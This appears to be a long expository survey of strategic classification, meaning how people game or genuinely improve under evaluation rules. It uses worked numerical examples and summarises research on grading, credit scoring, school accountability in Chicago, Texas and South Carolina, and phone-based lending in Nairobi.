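Randomness can also discourage gaming by making a small rise in the score less valuable. Suppose a college wants applicants who know at least 60 topics, and there is one applicant at each point on the scale. Applicants can raise their scores only through tricks, which cost 0.1 per point, and a place is worth 1. If the college sets the bar at 70, it admits exactly the applicants it wants, but the ten qualified applicants between 60 and 70 spend about 5 in total on tricks to reach the bar.

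The college could instead reject everyone below 55, accept everyone above 65, and raise the chance of admission by 10 percentage points for each point in between. The benefit of an extra point then equals what an applicant gives up to get it, so nobody gains by gaming. The college makes about 2.5 mistakes on average. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the random rule halves the total loss.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, found that an evaluator needs random rules to maximize accuracy minus qualified people's manipulation costs. In many cases, nobody changes their features under the best rule. This prevents manipulation but can also discourage study. If learning a topic costs more than 0.1, the college's random rule gives nobody a reason to learn it.

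The college would also find it hard to keep to this rule, because once nobody games, scores are accurate and it would rather use a bar of 60. An evaluator that flattens its rule to keep scores informative faces the same temptation.

### Learning more by observing less

An evaluator can sometimes avoid this temptation by giving up some of its information. We adapt an example from *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) to job applicants. An employer wants to hire only the able applicants, who make up two-thirds of the pool. Applicants choose between a hard course and an easy one, neither of which teaches anything useful. Able applicants prefer the hard course by 1 unit, the others prefer the easy course by 1 unit, and everyone values the job at 2 units.

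If the employer could see which course each person took and hired only those who took the hard one, everyone would take it. The employer would then learn nothing from the choice of course, hire everyone and be right two-thirds of the time.

Suppose an agency sees the courses instead, and the employer sees only the agency's recommendations. The agency recommends everyone from the hard course and a random half of those from the easy course. A less able applicant now gets 2 from the hard course. The easy course gives 1 plus a half chance of another 2, which also averages 2, so less able applicants are willing to take it. The employer is then right five-sixths of the time.

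An employer that saw the courses could not credibly promise the same thing, because it would know that everyone from the easy course was unsuitable. The agency's recommendations hide who took the easy course, and four-fifths of the people it recommends are able, so the employer is willing to follow its advice. Whitmeyer proves that when the evaluator has only two possible decisions, the best way of hiding information is always as good for the evaluator as full commitment. But in Ball's credit-scoring model, where the lender can choose from a range of decisions, using an intermediary does less well than full commitment by the lender.

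The agency improves the employer's information without making anyone more productive. If the hard course taught something useful, the scheme would discourage the less able applicants from learning it.

### Grading the same student twice

Repeated grading can make studying worthwhile in the class where no single published rule could. Suppose the teacher weights the two grades equally in each of two terms, and a student has ten hours per term. Studying adds 10 points to the current term's overall grade and another 10 to the next term's, because the knowledge lasts. Cheating adds 15 points in the current term and nothing later. Let *d* be the *discount factor*, how much the student values a point next term relative to a point now.

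In the first term, studying is worth 10 + 10*d* and cheating is worth 15, so the student cheats if *d* is below 0.5 and studies if it is above. In the second term there are no later grades to consider, so the student cheats whatever *d* is.

| Plan | Total value, *d* = 0.4 | Total value, *d* = 0.5 | Total value, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat in both terms | 21 | 22.5 | 28.5 |
| Study, then cheat | 20 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
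| Study in both terms | 18 | 20 | 28 |

If the student remembers only 80 per cent of the material, *d* must be above 0.625. The teacher can make up for impatience by giving the second term more weight. When *d* is 0.4, counting second-term grades one and a half times makes studying in the first term worth 16, which is enough.

*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to any number of rounds, without discounting. A *state*, such as a student's knowledge, carries over between rounds and grows with past effort. Before the first round, the evaluator announces a rule for each round. The agent has a fixed effort budget per round and plans its effort to maximise the sum of all its scores, so it considers how effort affects both the current score and every later one.

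Their main theorem resembles the one for a single round. A sequence of linear rules can induce a plan unless the agent could match or beat the plan's features in every round while leaving some effort unused. In our example, the teacher can't induce studying in the second term, because the student could get the same grades by cheating for less than seven hours. But a student who never studied could not match the second-term grades of someone who studied first and then cheated.

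If a fraction *g* of what students learn carries over, an hour of studying is better for them than an hour of cheating when 1 + *g* × (number of later rounds) is above 1.5. Even if *g* is only 0.1, more than five later rounds are enough. Harris and colleagues show that a long enough horizon always makes the wanted activity the better choice if it accumulates faster than the others. That condition can fail, because cheating can accumulate too. If a student in the two-term example builds up a bank of stolen answers that keeps more than a third of its value, cheating is the better choice however patient the student is.

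Harris and colleagues also state that, without diminishing returns, the average of two inducible plans is inducible, and they rely on this to find the best plan in polynomial time. The language school described earlier is a one-round counterexample. It can get students to practise only French or only Spanish, but not to split their time between them. The algorithm's guarantee therefore doesn't hold in general.

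### Promotion and relegation

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a test that can promote people, relegate them or leave them at their current level each period. The model accounts for how skills fade and how success can bring better teaching. Its state is a person's level and true skill.

Suppose students at a language institute forget 20 per cent of their skill between terms. Their class adds 1 point of skill per term for each level it is above the first. Learning a point takes 1 unit of effort and faking one takes 0.4. Students give next term's payoffs 90 per cent of the weight they give this term's.

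If there were only one test, students would always fake. But a point of learning leaves 0.8 points next term, which saves the student 0.8 then, worth 0.72 now. The net cost of learning is therefore 0.28, which is less than the cost of faking. In general, if *g* is the share of skill retained, people never choose to improve when

(1 − *dg*) × cost of improving > cost of gaming.

No choice of pass marks can get around this limit. Even when the limit isn't binding, the institute has to space its levels well. Huang and colleagues suggest setting each level's requirement at the skill a student at that level would keep without further effort, which here is 0 for the first level, 5 for the second, 10 for the third and 15 for the fourth. For example, a third-level student with 10 points forgets 2 and gains 2 from the class, so they stay at 10.

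This student can reach the fourth level by learning 5 points, at a cost of 5. At that level, forgetting and the class again cancel out, so the student can stay there without further effort. A student who fakes 5 points has to fake 4 next term, then 3.2, and so on until the class closes the gap. Discounted to today, the faking costs about 7.1, so learning costs less. But the student will learn only if the promotion is worth at least 5, which requires a reward of at least 0.5 per term.

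Huang and colleagues prove that this spacing can lead students to any level through honest effort alone, provided the reward is large enough and gaming isn't too easy. In this example, faking a point has to take effort of at least about 0.38. If higher classes taught nothing extra, there would be a ceiling, because at some level replacing forgotten skill would take more effort than the reward is worth. The proof assumes that every level adds as much skill as the one below it, which is hard to believe of a real school.

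In one simulation where gaming was easier, an agent gamed its way to the top of five levels, then repeatedly dropped back and gamed its way up again. The benefits of high rank gradually raised its true quality, until one round of honest effort was enough to keep it at the top permanently.

The evaluator also has to judge correctly how patient people are and how well they retain improvements. Huang and colleagues simulated borrowers whose starting quality followed the distribution of real credit scores. When the evaluator overestimated retention by 10 per cent, it lost 82 per cent of its payoff and every borrower ended up gaming. Underestimating retention by 30 per cent reduced its payoff by only 0.2 per cent. An evaluator that is unsure should therefore assume that improvements fade quickly and set less ambitious requirements.

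### Tests that may give no verdict

In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study a related model in which tests are uncertain and higher levels offer no extra teaching. The state is again level and skill. If the classifier estimates that someone has probability *p* of meeting the standard, it makes no decision with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5, it never promotes or relegates anyone. When *p* is 0.9, it promotes 58 per cent of people, relegates 6 per cent and leaves the rest where they are. Students who want promotion therefore have to clear the standard comfortably.

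The paper compares students who never cheat with students who never study, assuming that both look only one term ahead. If requirements rise in small enough steps that forgetting never makes honest effort pointless, the honest students spend most of their time near the top level. Those who never study lose all their skill and gather around the highest level that is still worth cheating to reach without any skill. Honest students also have a higher average payoff if the steps are small enough, though the proof doesn't cover cases where cheating is far easier than studying or the rewards are very large.

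This comparison doesn't show that students would choose to be honest, because a student who looks one term ahead and can choose freely will cheat, which costs less than studying. Huang and colleagues used only simulations to study students who plan further ahead. In those simulations, the best plan sometimes involved more studying than cheating, especially when the steps were small. In their main comparison, cheating cost only slightly less, at 0.75 per point against 0.80 for studying.

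They also simulated students who choose at random each term whether to study or cheat. Students who studied less than about a tenth of the time made the tests less accurate than students who never studied did, because a little real skill let them reach more levels and cheat there too.

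## Who gains and who loses when an evaluation rewards effort?

An evaluator can judge a rule by its accuracy, or by how much the average person improves under it. Neither measure shows which people make the effort and which get the rewards. Suppose a college offers a certificate to two groups of 100 students, who all start out knowing 50 topics. Students in the first group have free evenings and can learn up to 10 more topics. Students in the second group work in the evenings and can learn up to 4. Everyone who can pass does, and nobody learns more than they need to.

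| Pass mark | Topics learned, free evenings | Topics learned, evening jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A college that cares only about the average should choose the higher pass mark. But all of the gain then goes to the students with free evenings, and the others give up.

### Unequal costs of gaming

Responding to an evaluation can also be harder for some groups than for others when the effort teaches them nothing. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an evaluator that must use one rule for two groups, one of which can manipulate its features more easily. Labels are fixed, so manipulation never makes anyone qualified.

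Suppose a college wants applicants whose natural score is at least 60, and a place is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point through tricks costs 0.05 for applicants with tutors and 0.10 for those without, so applicants with tutors will add at most 20 points and the others at most 10. The two groups are the same size, and natural scores in each are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Bar | Tutored, wrongly accepted | Untutored, wrongly accepted | Untutored, wrongly rejected | Burden on qualified, tutored | Burden on qualified, untutored |
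|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A bar of 70 makes no mistakes on untutored applicants, and a bar of 80 makes none on tutored ones. Hu and colleagues prove that an evaluator whose only aim is to minimise mistakes will always choose a bar in this range. Any mistakes it makes will be accepting unqualified people from the group that can raise its scores more easily, or rejecting qualified people from the other group. Differences in gaming ability, which earlier appeared as noise in the score, here favour the group that games more easily.

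The last two columns use *social burden*, a measure from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). Social burden is the minimum cost for a qualified person to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people, whether or not they would actually incur it. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming imposes a higher burden. If one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the gap between the groups' burdens also widens.

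In the table, raising the bar from 60 to 70 cuts wrong decisions from 15 per cent of applicants to 5 per cent. Raising it again to 80 leaves them at 5 per cent and quadruples the burden on both groups. A college that gives any weight to the burden on applicants should therefore stop at 70. Bars of 70 and 80 are equally accurate because each further point takes the same effort as the last. Hu and colleagues show that, in a similar case, an evaluator prefers the higher bar if each further point takes more effort than the last, and the lower one if it takes less.

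A higher bar can burden one group more than another even if raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. With a higher bar, a larger share of creditworthy black borrowers than of creditworthy white borrowers would therefore need to raise their scores to qualify. The size of the burden the researchers calculated depends on their assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score.

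Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and defending against it fully. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change what an aid agency sees, but the agency can't ignore false claims either. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows how to train classifiers that trade accuracy against such social effects.

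### Why a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

A subsidy meant to help the disadvantaged group can lead the college to raise its bar. Suppose the college has set its bar at 70 and now offers to pay half the cost of tricks for untutored applicants. They will then add up to 20 points, as tutored applicants do. A bar of 80 would now sort both groups without error, so the college raises its bar to that level.

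| Natural score of untutored applicant | Cost before the subsidy, bar at 70 | Cost after the subsidy, bar at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 |

Only the college gains. Many untutored applicants lose because they need more points than before. Tutored applicants lose as well. Those who start between 50 and 60 no longer get in, and half of the qualified ones have to put in more effort.

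Hu and colleagues give an example in which some recipients also lose their places. The evaluator pays 44 per cent of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises its threshold from about 40 to 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The new rule excludes members of that group who start between 30 and 35, although they are qualified. A member who starts at 35 still gets in, but at a cost of 0.99 instead of 0.47.

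The harm comes from the higher bar. If our college had used a bar of 80 all along, the subsidy would have let in qualified untutored applicants who start between 60 and 70. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious evaluator promise to keep its rule the same when it introduces a subsidy. But at a bar of 70, the subsidy would also let in unqualified untutored applicants who start between 50 and 60. The college would be paying to make its decisions worse, so it would be tempted to break that promise and raise the bar.

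### Which of these conclusions need fixed labels?

If every point applicants gain is instead real learning, a college that sets its bar at 60 makes no mistakes in either group. Applicants who are already qualified don't have to do anything, so the college no longer has to choose between accuracy and sparing them effort. A subsidy for untutored applicants lets those who start between 40 and 50 become qualified, and gives the college no reason to raise its bar. The mistakes that favour one group, the rising burden and the harm from the subsidy all depend on the effort being gaming.

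The inequality remains, since without the subsidy 60 per cent of tutored applicants reach the bar, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Milli and colleagues say that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule also helps unqualified people improve. But Hu and colleagues warn that real improvement may make matters worse, because inequalities can deepen over time and then appear justified by the features that the evaluation rewarded.

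### Beliefs that discourage improvement

People also have less reason to improve if they expect the evaluator to overlook the result. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how this can keep two identical groups unequal.

Suppose the cost of becoming qualified for a good job is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among workers in each group, and the job is worth 0.9 to a worker. Employers can see each applicant's group and give everyone a test. Qualified workers pass it 70 per cent of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer loses three times as much by hiring an unqualified worker as it gains by hiring a qualified one. So it makes sense to hire people with unclear results only if at least three-quarters of them are qualified, which requires at least two-thirds of their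 group to be qualified.

| Employers' treatment of unclear results | Chance of the job if qualified | Chance of the job if unqualified | Value of qualifying | Share who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 100% | 20% | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reject | 70% | 0% | 0.63 | 63% |

If employers trust a group, 72 per cent of its members qualify, which is enough to justify the trust. Only 63 per cent qualify if employers doubt the group, just too few to prove the doubt wrong. Both policies are fixed-point rules, and employers may go on trusting one group and doubting the other indefinitely. A single employer can't change this, because workers decide whether to qualify before they know who will assess them. Employers and the doubted workers would all be better off if the doubt disappeared.

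A government might require employers to give good jobs to both groups at the same rate. Coate and Loury find that this removes the stereotype under some conditions, for example when the test reveals little about who is qualified. But in our example it can reduce the share of the doubted group that qualifies. If that group makes up less than about 5.5 per cent of workers, employers can comply at the smallest loss by hiring some of its members who fail the test. That makes qualifying less worthwhile, so fewer of them qualify, and employers then have to hire more who fail. The share that qualifies gradually falls from 63 per cent to 28 per cent.

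Laboratory evidence is more favourable to the policy. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome, but where the theory predicted the bad one, participants invested more than it predicted. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

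### Learned rules and unequal groups

Coate and Loury's groups are identical, and their employers see a single test result. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend the model to classifiers that use many features and keep updating on new data. They also let qualified people in different groups look different. A person invests if

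reward × (chance of acceptance if qualified − chance of acceptance if unqualified) > cost.

Suppose qualified people score between 60 and 100 in the first group and between 80 and 100 in the second, perhaps because the test overstates what the second group knows. Unqualified people score anywhere below their group's range. The groups are equal in size, the reward is 0.4 and costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The evaluator loses as much from a wrong acceptance as it gains from a right one, and it must use one bar for everyone.

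| Bar | First group, share who qualify | Second group, share who qualify | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| 67 | 33% | 33% | No |
| 80 | 20% | 40% | Yes |

With a bar of 80, half of the qualified people in the first group miss it, so fewer try to qualify. A bar of 60 also weakens the incentive to qualify in the second group, because a quarter of its unqualified people get in anyway. The bar of 67 treats the groups equally, but the slightest difference between them moves the evaluator towards 60 or 80, so which group does well depends on history.

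If the evaluator could use a separate bar for each group, 40 per cent of both would qualify. Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules help whenever a perfect rule exists within each group. Where no such rule exists, a group that starts with few qualified members may face a rule so strict that its members stop investing, as in Coate and Loury's model. A shared rule might have prevented this. In one simulation based on American credit scores, separate rules raised the share of qualified people among white and Asian borrowers and lowered it among black and Hispanic borrowers. The differences were below three percentage points, but they were much larger under some other assumptions about costs.

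Subsidies for real investment do better here than subsidies for gaming. Liu and colleagues prove that subsidizing investment creates an equilibrium with more qualified people, even when no rule classifies everyone correctly, but the population may not reach it. In their simulations, a very large subsidy for black borrowers set off a cycle in which a smaller share qualified on average than under a moderate subsidy. Large subsidies for one group also sometimes reduced investment by other groups.

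### Choosing targets for several groups

An evaluator can also offer more than one target. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement*, assume that all effort produces real improvement and that people aim for the nearest target above their current level, if they can reach it. An extra target can then reduce improvement. If the college in the first example offers certificates at both 54 and 60 topics, the students with free evenings stop at 54, and the average gain falls from 5 topics to 4.

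The paper considers three objectives:

- the largest total improvement;
- the largest improvement for whichever group improves least;
- a guarantee that every group gets at least a certain fraction of what it could have gained if the evaluator had cared only about that group.

To maximise the total gain, the evaluator need only consider targets at someone's starting level or at the highest level someone can reach. If a target lies anywhere else, raising it slightly makes everyone who aims for it learn more and keeps it within their reach. The algorithm tries each candidate as the lowest target, adds up the gains of the people who would reach it, and then solves the same problem for those who start at or above it. With several groups, it keeps a list of combinations of group gains and drops any that another combination beats. The evaluator can then pick the combination that suits its objective.

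If a college chooses the best target for each group separately and then offers all of them, some students can learn much less than they could have. Suppose everyone can learn up to 10 more topics, and one group starts at 50 while another starts at 59. Their ideal targets are 60 and 69. If the college offers both, the second group stops at 60 and learns only one topic. If it lowers the first target to 59, the first group learns 9 topics and the second learns 10.

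When everyone can improve by the same amount and there are at least as many targets as groups, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that some set of targets gives each of *g* groups at least 1/(16*g*³) of its own best result. For two groups, this guarantee is only 1/128, although the best set may do far better. When people differ in how much they can improve, no such guarantee is possible. If the students with evening jobs could learn only one topic, any target that helped them would also limit the others to one topic.

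This conflict depends on people stopping once they reach the nearest target. A college could make the higher certificate valuable enough that students with free evenings keep going. It could also reduce the difference in free time between students, for example by paying them to study instead of working in the evenings.

### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Every model so far takes the evaluator's definition of quality as given. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling a response "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system.

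Malte Ziewitz studied how British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results decide which techniques are acceptable. Kozlowska (2021) summarises the research in *Rethinking Gaming*. It starts from a 2011 scandal in which the retailer J.C. Penney climbed Google's rankings with the help of links from irrelevant pages, and Google pushed it back down. Most of the consultants' work is less clear-cut, so they have to keep judging what is acceptable. Ziewitz argues that talk of "gaming the system" hides this work by dividing users into good and bad. Kozlowska asks, for instance, whether swapping links is acceptable if buying them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a large retailer.

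Google could reply that it doesn't need to judge anyone's character, because irrelevant links raise a page's rank without making it more useful and push down pages that searchers would rather find. This reply works well for the J.C. Penney case but is less convincing for techniques that may also help searchers, such as rewriting a page in the words they use. If Google doesn't make clear which of these techniques it allows, careful sites are hurt by having to guess, so it should at least publish clearer rules.

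Jenna Burrell and co-authors argued in 2019, as Miller and colleagues report, that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule used to judge them, whether or not it improves anything. An evaluator's strongest reply is that many decisions are competitive, so an applicant who games a ranking takes a place from someone else. The people best able to do this are often those with the most money. A right to correct errors and appeal would spread control more evenly, and without one, evaluators are in a weak position to complain about gaming.

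The evaluator faces a harder problem with the families Virginia Eubanks describes, who may avoid public services in case using them raises their child-welfare risk score. An agency could say that past use of services helps it find children in danger, and that ignoring that information would leave some of them unprotected. But a family that turns down help lowers its score without making the child safer, and may make the child less safe. The agency's best defence is therefore to change the rule, for example by no longer counting services that families seek voluntarily, and then to check whether more families ask for help and how many children at risk it misses.

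## Do people evaluated in practice improve or game?

Miller and colleagues define improvement as a rise in quality caused by the rule, but in the field nobody can observe quality directly. Researchers instead look for an outcome that depends on quality but that the rule does not reward. If a city rewards schools for scores on one test, researchers can check students' scores on a second test, or their earnings ten years later. These should also rise if students learned more, but not if the gains on the first test came from tricks that work only on that test.

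This *unrewarded-outcome test* can mislead. Students may learn geometry yet still do no better on a second test that contains little of it, or they may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. An unrewarded outcome can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a growing economy, so researchers need a comparison group that did not face the same incentives. An informative response also fails the test, even when it helps the evaluator.

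### Two tests in Chicago

In 1996–97 Chicago's public schools attached consequences to a test they had used for years. Students in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15 per cent of students met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used about 767,000 student records from 1993 to 2000 to predict what scores would have been without the policy, given students' backgrounds, earlier results and the existing trend. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. For comparison, an experiment in Tennessee that cut classes from 22 students to 15 raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations. Scores did not jump in the same way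 in five other large Midwestern cities that had no comparable policy.

Chicago's students also took a state test that did not affect promotion or probation. Jacob could follow scores on it only until 1998, when Illinois replaced it. The ranges below cover the three grades.

| Change relative to earlier trends | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded test, 1998 | +0.21 to +0.31 | +0.17 to +0.21 |
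| State test, 1997–98, compared with other Illinois cities | −0.15 to −0.06 | −0.18 to +0.02 |

The first row is in standard deviations of students' scores and the second in standard deviations of school averages, so only the signs are comparable. Chicago's results on the state test kept rising under the policy, but no faster than before. Jacob concludes that the gains on the rewarded test came mainly from skills specific to that test and from greater effort.

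The comparison is imperfect because the state test was the more important of the two before 1996. Newspapers published its results, and from 1995 Illinois used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the earlier rise may therefore have been inflation too, in which case Jacob's baseline is too high a standard for the later years.

Answers to individual questions give a better idea of what students were doing. Students took the same version of the rewarded test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. In mathematics, the share of correct answers in 1998 was 3.9 percentage points higher on computation and basic number concepts, but only 1.7 points higher on estimation, interpreting data and solving problems. Basic skills make up a large part of the rewarded test and a smaller part of the state test. Teachers seem to have done what Koretz calls reallocation and alignment, so their students got better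 at arithmetic but not necessarily at mathematics as a whole.

Reading gains were similar across types of question but larger towards the end of the test. Students did 3.6 points better on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 points better on the last fifth, which suggests that they used to give up early and now kept concentrating. Guessing at questions they would once have left blank could explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the overall gains. Concentrating for longer on the day does not make anyone a better reader, but a student who gives up halfway gets a score that understates what they can do, so some of this effort was probably an informative response.

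Between 1996 and 1998, scores also rose in two subjects outside the policy, by 0.08 standard deviations in science and 0.05 in social studies, compared with 0.23 in mathematics and 0.17 in reading. These figures are not adjusted for earlier trends, and the science and social studies tests belonged to the same series as the rewarded ones, so practice with the format may have raised scores. Still, there is no sign that students learned less science than before.

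Schools also changed which students' scores counted. By 1998 the share of students in special education was 14 to 24 per cent higher than Jacob would have expected, and the city left out many of these students' scores. The lowest-scoring schools accounted for most of the increase. Teachers also held more students back before they reached a grade where the test decided promotion. The share repeating grades four, five and seven rose from just over 1 per cent to between two and a half and three times that level in 1997.

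Chicago introduced its rewards and penalties for students and schools everywhere at once, so Jacob cannot say with confidence which of them caused the changes. A study of test scores also could not show whether students were better off as adults.

### Texas students at college and at work

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 students who started at Texas public high schools between 1995 and 1999. Texas rated each school mainly by its pass rate on tenth-grade exams, using the lowest rate for any combination of subject and student group. To avoid the "Low-Performing" label, a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. The "Recognized" label required 70 per cent, and later 80.

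Because the requirements kept rising, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues compared students at the same school who had similar earlier results but faced different amounts of pressure. The table shows the effects on students who had failed an exam in eighth grade.

| | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the mathematics exam on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
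| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Earnings in the year they turned 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about 10 per cent of these students went to a four-year college, so an effect of 1.9 points is large. College and earnings did not count towards a school's rating, so pressure to avoid the lowest rating passes the unrewarded-outcome test, and pressure to get a high one fails it badly. Students who had passed their eighth-grade exams showed no clear long-run effect of either kind of pressure. However, in a second version of the analysis, which also used year-to-year changes in schools' intakes, the benefits of avoiding the lowest rating were spread more evenly across students.

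Deming and colleagues think schools responded to ratings in whatever way was easiest. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 students in each year group, of whom 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade mathematics. It could avoid that rating only by raising the results of many students. Its students took more mathematics, including courses well beyond the level of the exam. A typical school close to a high rating had 114 students in each year group, of whom 84 per cent had passed, so a few students could decide its rating.

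The easiest way to deal with these few students was to move them into special education, where their scores would not count. In schools close to a high rating, students who had failed an eighth-grade exam became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education, from a base of about 2 per cent. They also earned fewer mathematics credits. When Deming and colleagues control for special education placement, the long-run harm disappears. This suggests that placement explains the harm but does not prove it, because schools did not choose these students at random.

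The arithmetic of pass rates is a further reason, which the paper doesn't mention. Suppose 30 of a school's 100 students pass. Teaching one more student enough to pass raises the rate to 31 per cent, but exempting a student who would have failed raises it only to 30.3 per cent. If 80 students pass, teaching one more raises the rate to 81 per cent and exempting one raises it to 80.8 per cent. An exemption raises the rate less than a third as much as an extra pass at the first school and about four-fifths as much at the second, so exempting students is a much closer substitute for teaching where most students already pass.

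Every school in the study faced the Texas rules, so the results compare more pressure with less. They do not show what would have happened without ratings. The statewide rise in scores doesn't show that either. The share of students passing eighth-grade mathematics rose from 58 to 91 per cent in six years, but an analysis found that the tests became steadily easier between 1995 and 1998.

### Arrests and welfare in South Carolina

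*School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency* (Eren, Figlio and colleagues, 2023) uses records of more than 160,000 students who entered 194 South Carolina high schools between 2000 and 2002 to follow them into their thirties. The state converted each school's results into an index, then used sharp cut-offs on the index to give the school one of five ratings. The paper compares schools just below a cut-off with schools just above it, a method economists call *regression discontinuity*. The two groups are much alike, except that the schools below the cut-off get a worse rating and come under more pressure.

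Near the bottom of the scale, students at schools that just missed the better rating were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be arrested as adults, a fall of about 8 per cent. Women from these schools were also 4.2 points less likely to rely on welfare programmes such as food stamps. The effects on men's use of welfare and on imprisonment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. None of these outcomes affected a school's rating.

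Low-rated schools also got help, including advice from specialist teachers, and the help might have caused the improvement. But schools in the lowest two categories got the same kind of help, and arrests fell more in the lowest category, where the threat of a state takeover was most serious. So pressure probably had some effect of its own.

Eren and colleagues found no clear effect on arrests or welfare at the cut-offs for the top ratings, although the schools on either side of those cut-offs were less alike. South Carolina allowed schools to exclude students from testing only under federal guidelines on disability and limited English. This made it much harder to exclude students as schools in Texas had done, which may be why high-rated schools did no visible harm.

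A later version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources* in November 2025. According to City Journal, it followed more than 54,000 students who entered ninth grade between 2000 and 2005 and again found fewer arrests. Eren told UC Riverside's news service (*School accountability yields long-term gains for students*, 2025) that the finding applies to schools at the bottom and may not be a general policy prescription.

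Paying teachers for performance can have similar effects. Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk studied a performance-pay programme and found that students stayed in education longer, and later committed fewer crimes and relied less on government assistance. They found little evidence that the programme had simply attracted different students or teachers.

### Showing borrowers their credit scores

Frankel and Kartik mention borrowers who open or close accounts to raise their credit scores, which would be pure gaming. Borrowers can also raise their scores by paying their bills on time. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman tested which method borrowers use when they know their score, in a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received messages saying they could look up their FICO score. Late payments fell in this group, and scores rose.

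Repayment itself, the outcome lenders care about, therefore changed. But repayment is also rewarded, because payment history is one of the main inputs to the score. The result is still reassuring because payment history is very close to the quality it is meant to measure, and borrowers can't build a record of on-time payments without paying on time. They could still find the money by running up debt elsewhere or falling behind with a landlord who doesn't report to credit agencies, so a stricter test would look at rent arrears or total debt.

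The experiment also changed what borrowers knew without changing the scoring rule or its rewards, so it doesn't show how people would respond if a good score became much more valuable, as when landlords start to check it.

### A prize for punctuality

Miller and colleagues take their evidence on punctuality from Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, who studied an industrial laundry company. One of its five plants introduced an award for good attendance, and the researchers used the other four for comparison. Workers who had often been late became more punctual, but mainly while they were eligible for the award. Some called in sick when they were going to be late, because that kept them eligible.

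Productivity, which the award did not reward, fell by 6 to 8 per cent among workers who had already had perfect attendance or high productivity. The researchers put the loss for the plant as a whole at 1.4 per cent. They attribute the fall to good workers losing motivation when others were paid for something the good workers had been doing anyway.

Calling in sick is a familiar kind of gaming. The fall in productivity is harder to explain with the models, because workers with perfect attendance had nothing to gain by changing their behaviour. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task can draw effort away from another, but these workers were not putting any more effort into attendance. An evaluator who looked only at the attendance records would have judged the scheme a success. Only one plant ran the scheme, so some other change there could account for part of the result.

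### The price of gaming a phone

In the school studies, researchers had to infer which responses took little effort. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this directly. Their app recorded how 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi used their phones, much as digital lenders in Kenya do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid out small sums instead.

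After some weeks without incentives, the researchers offered randomly chosen participants a reward for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. The table shows how many more times a week people did an action for each US cent they received per action.

| Behaviour rewarded | Extra actions per cent of reward |
|---|---|
| Sending texts | 24.5 |
| Weekend calls with people not in their contacts | 1.2 |
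| Missed incoming calls | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| Different people called in working hours | 0.5 |

People could easily inflate the number of texts they sent, because texts cost very little and sending them needs nobody else's help. Incoming calls and texts were generally harder to change than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th percentile, though people who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 10 per cent. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of variation in gaming ability destroys information.

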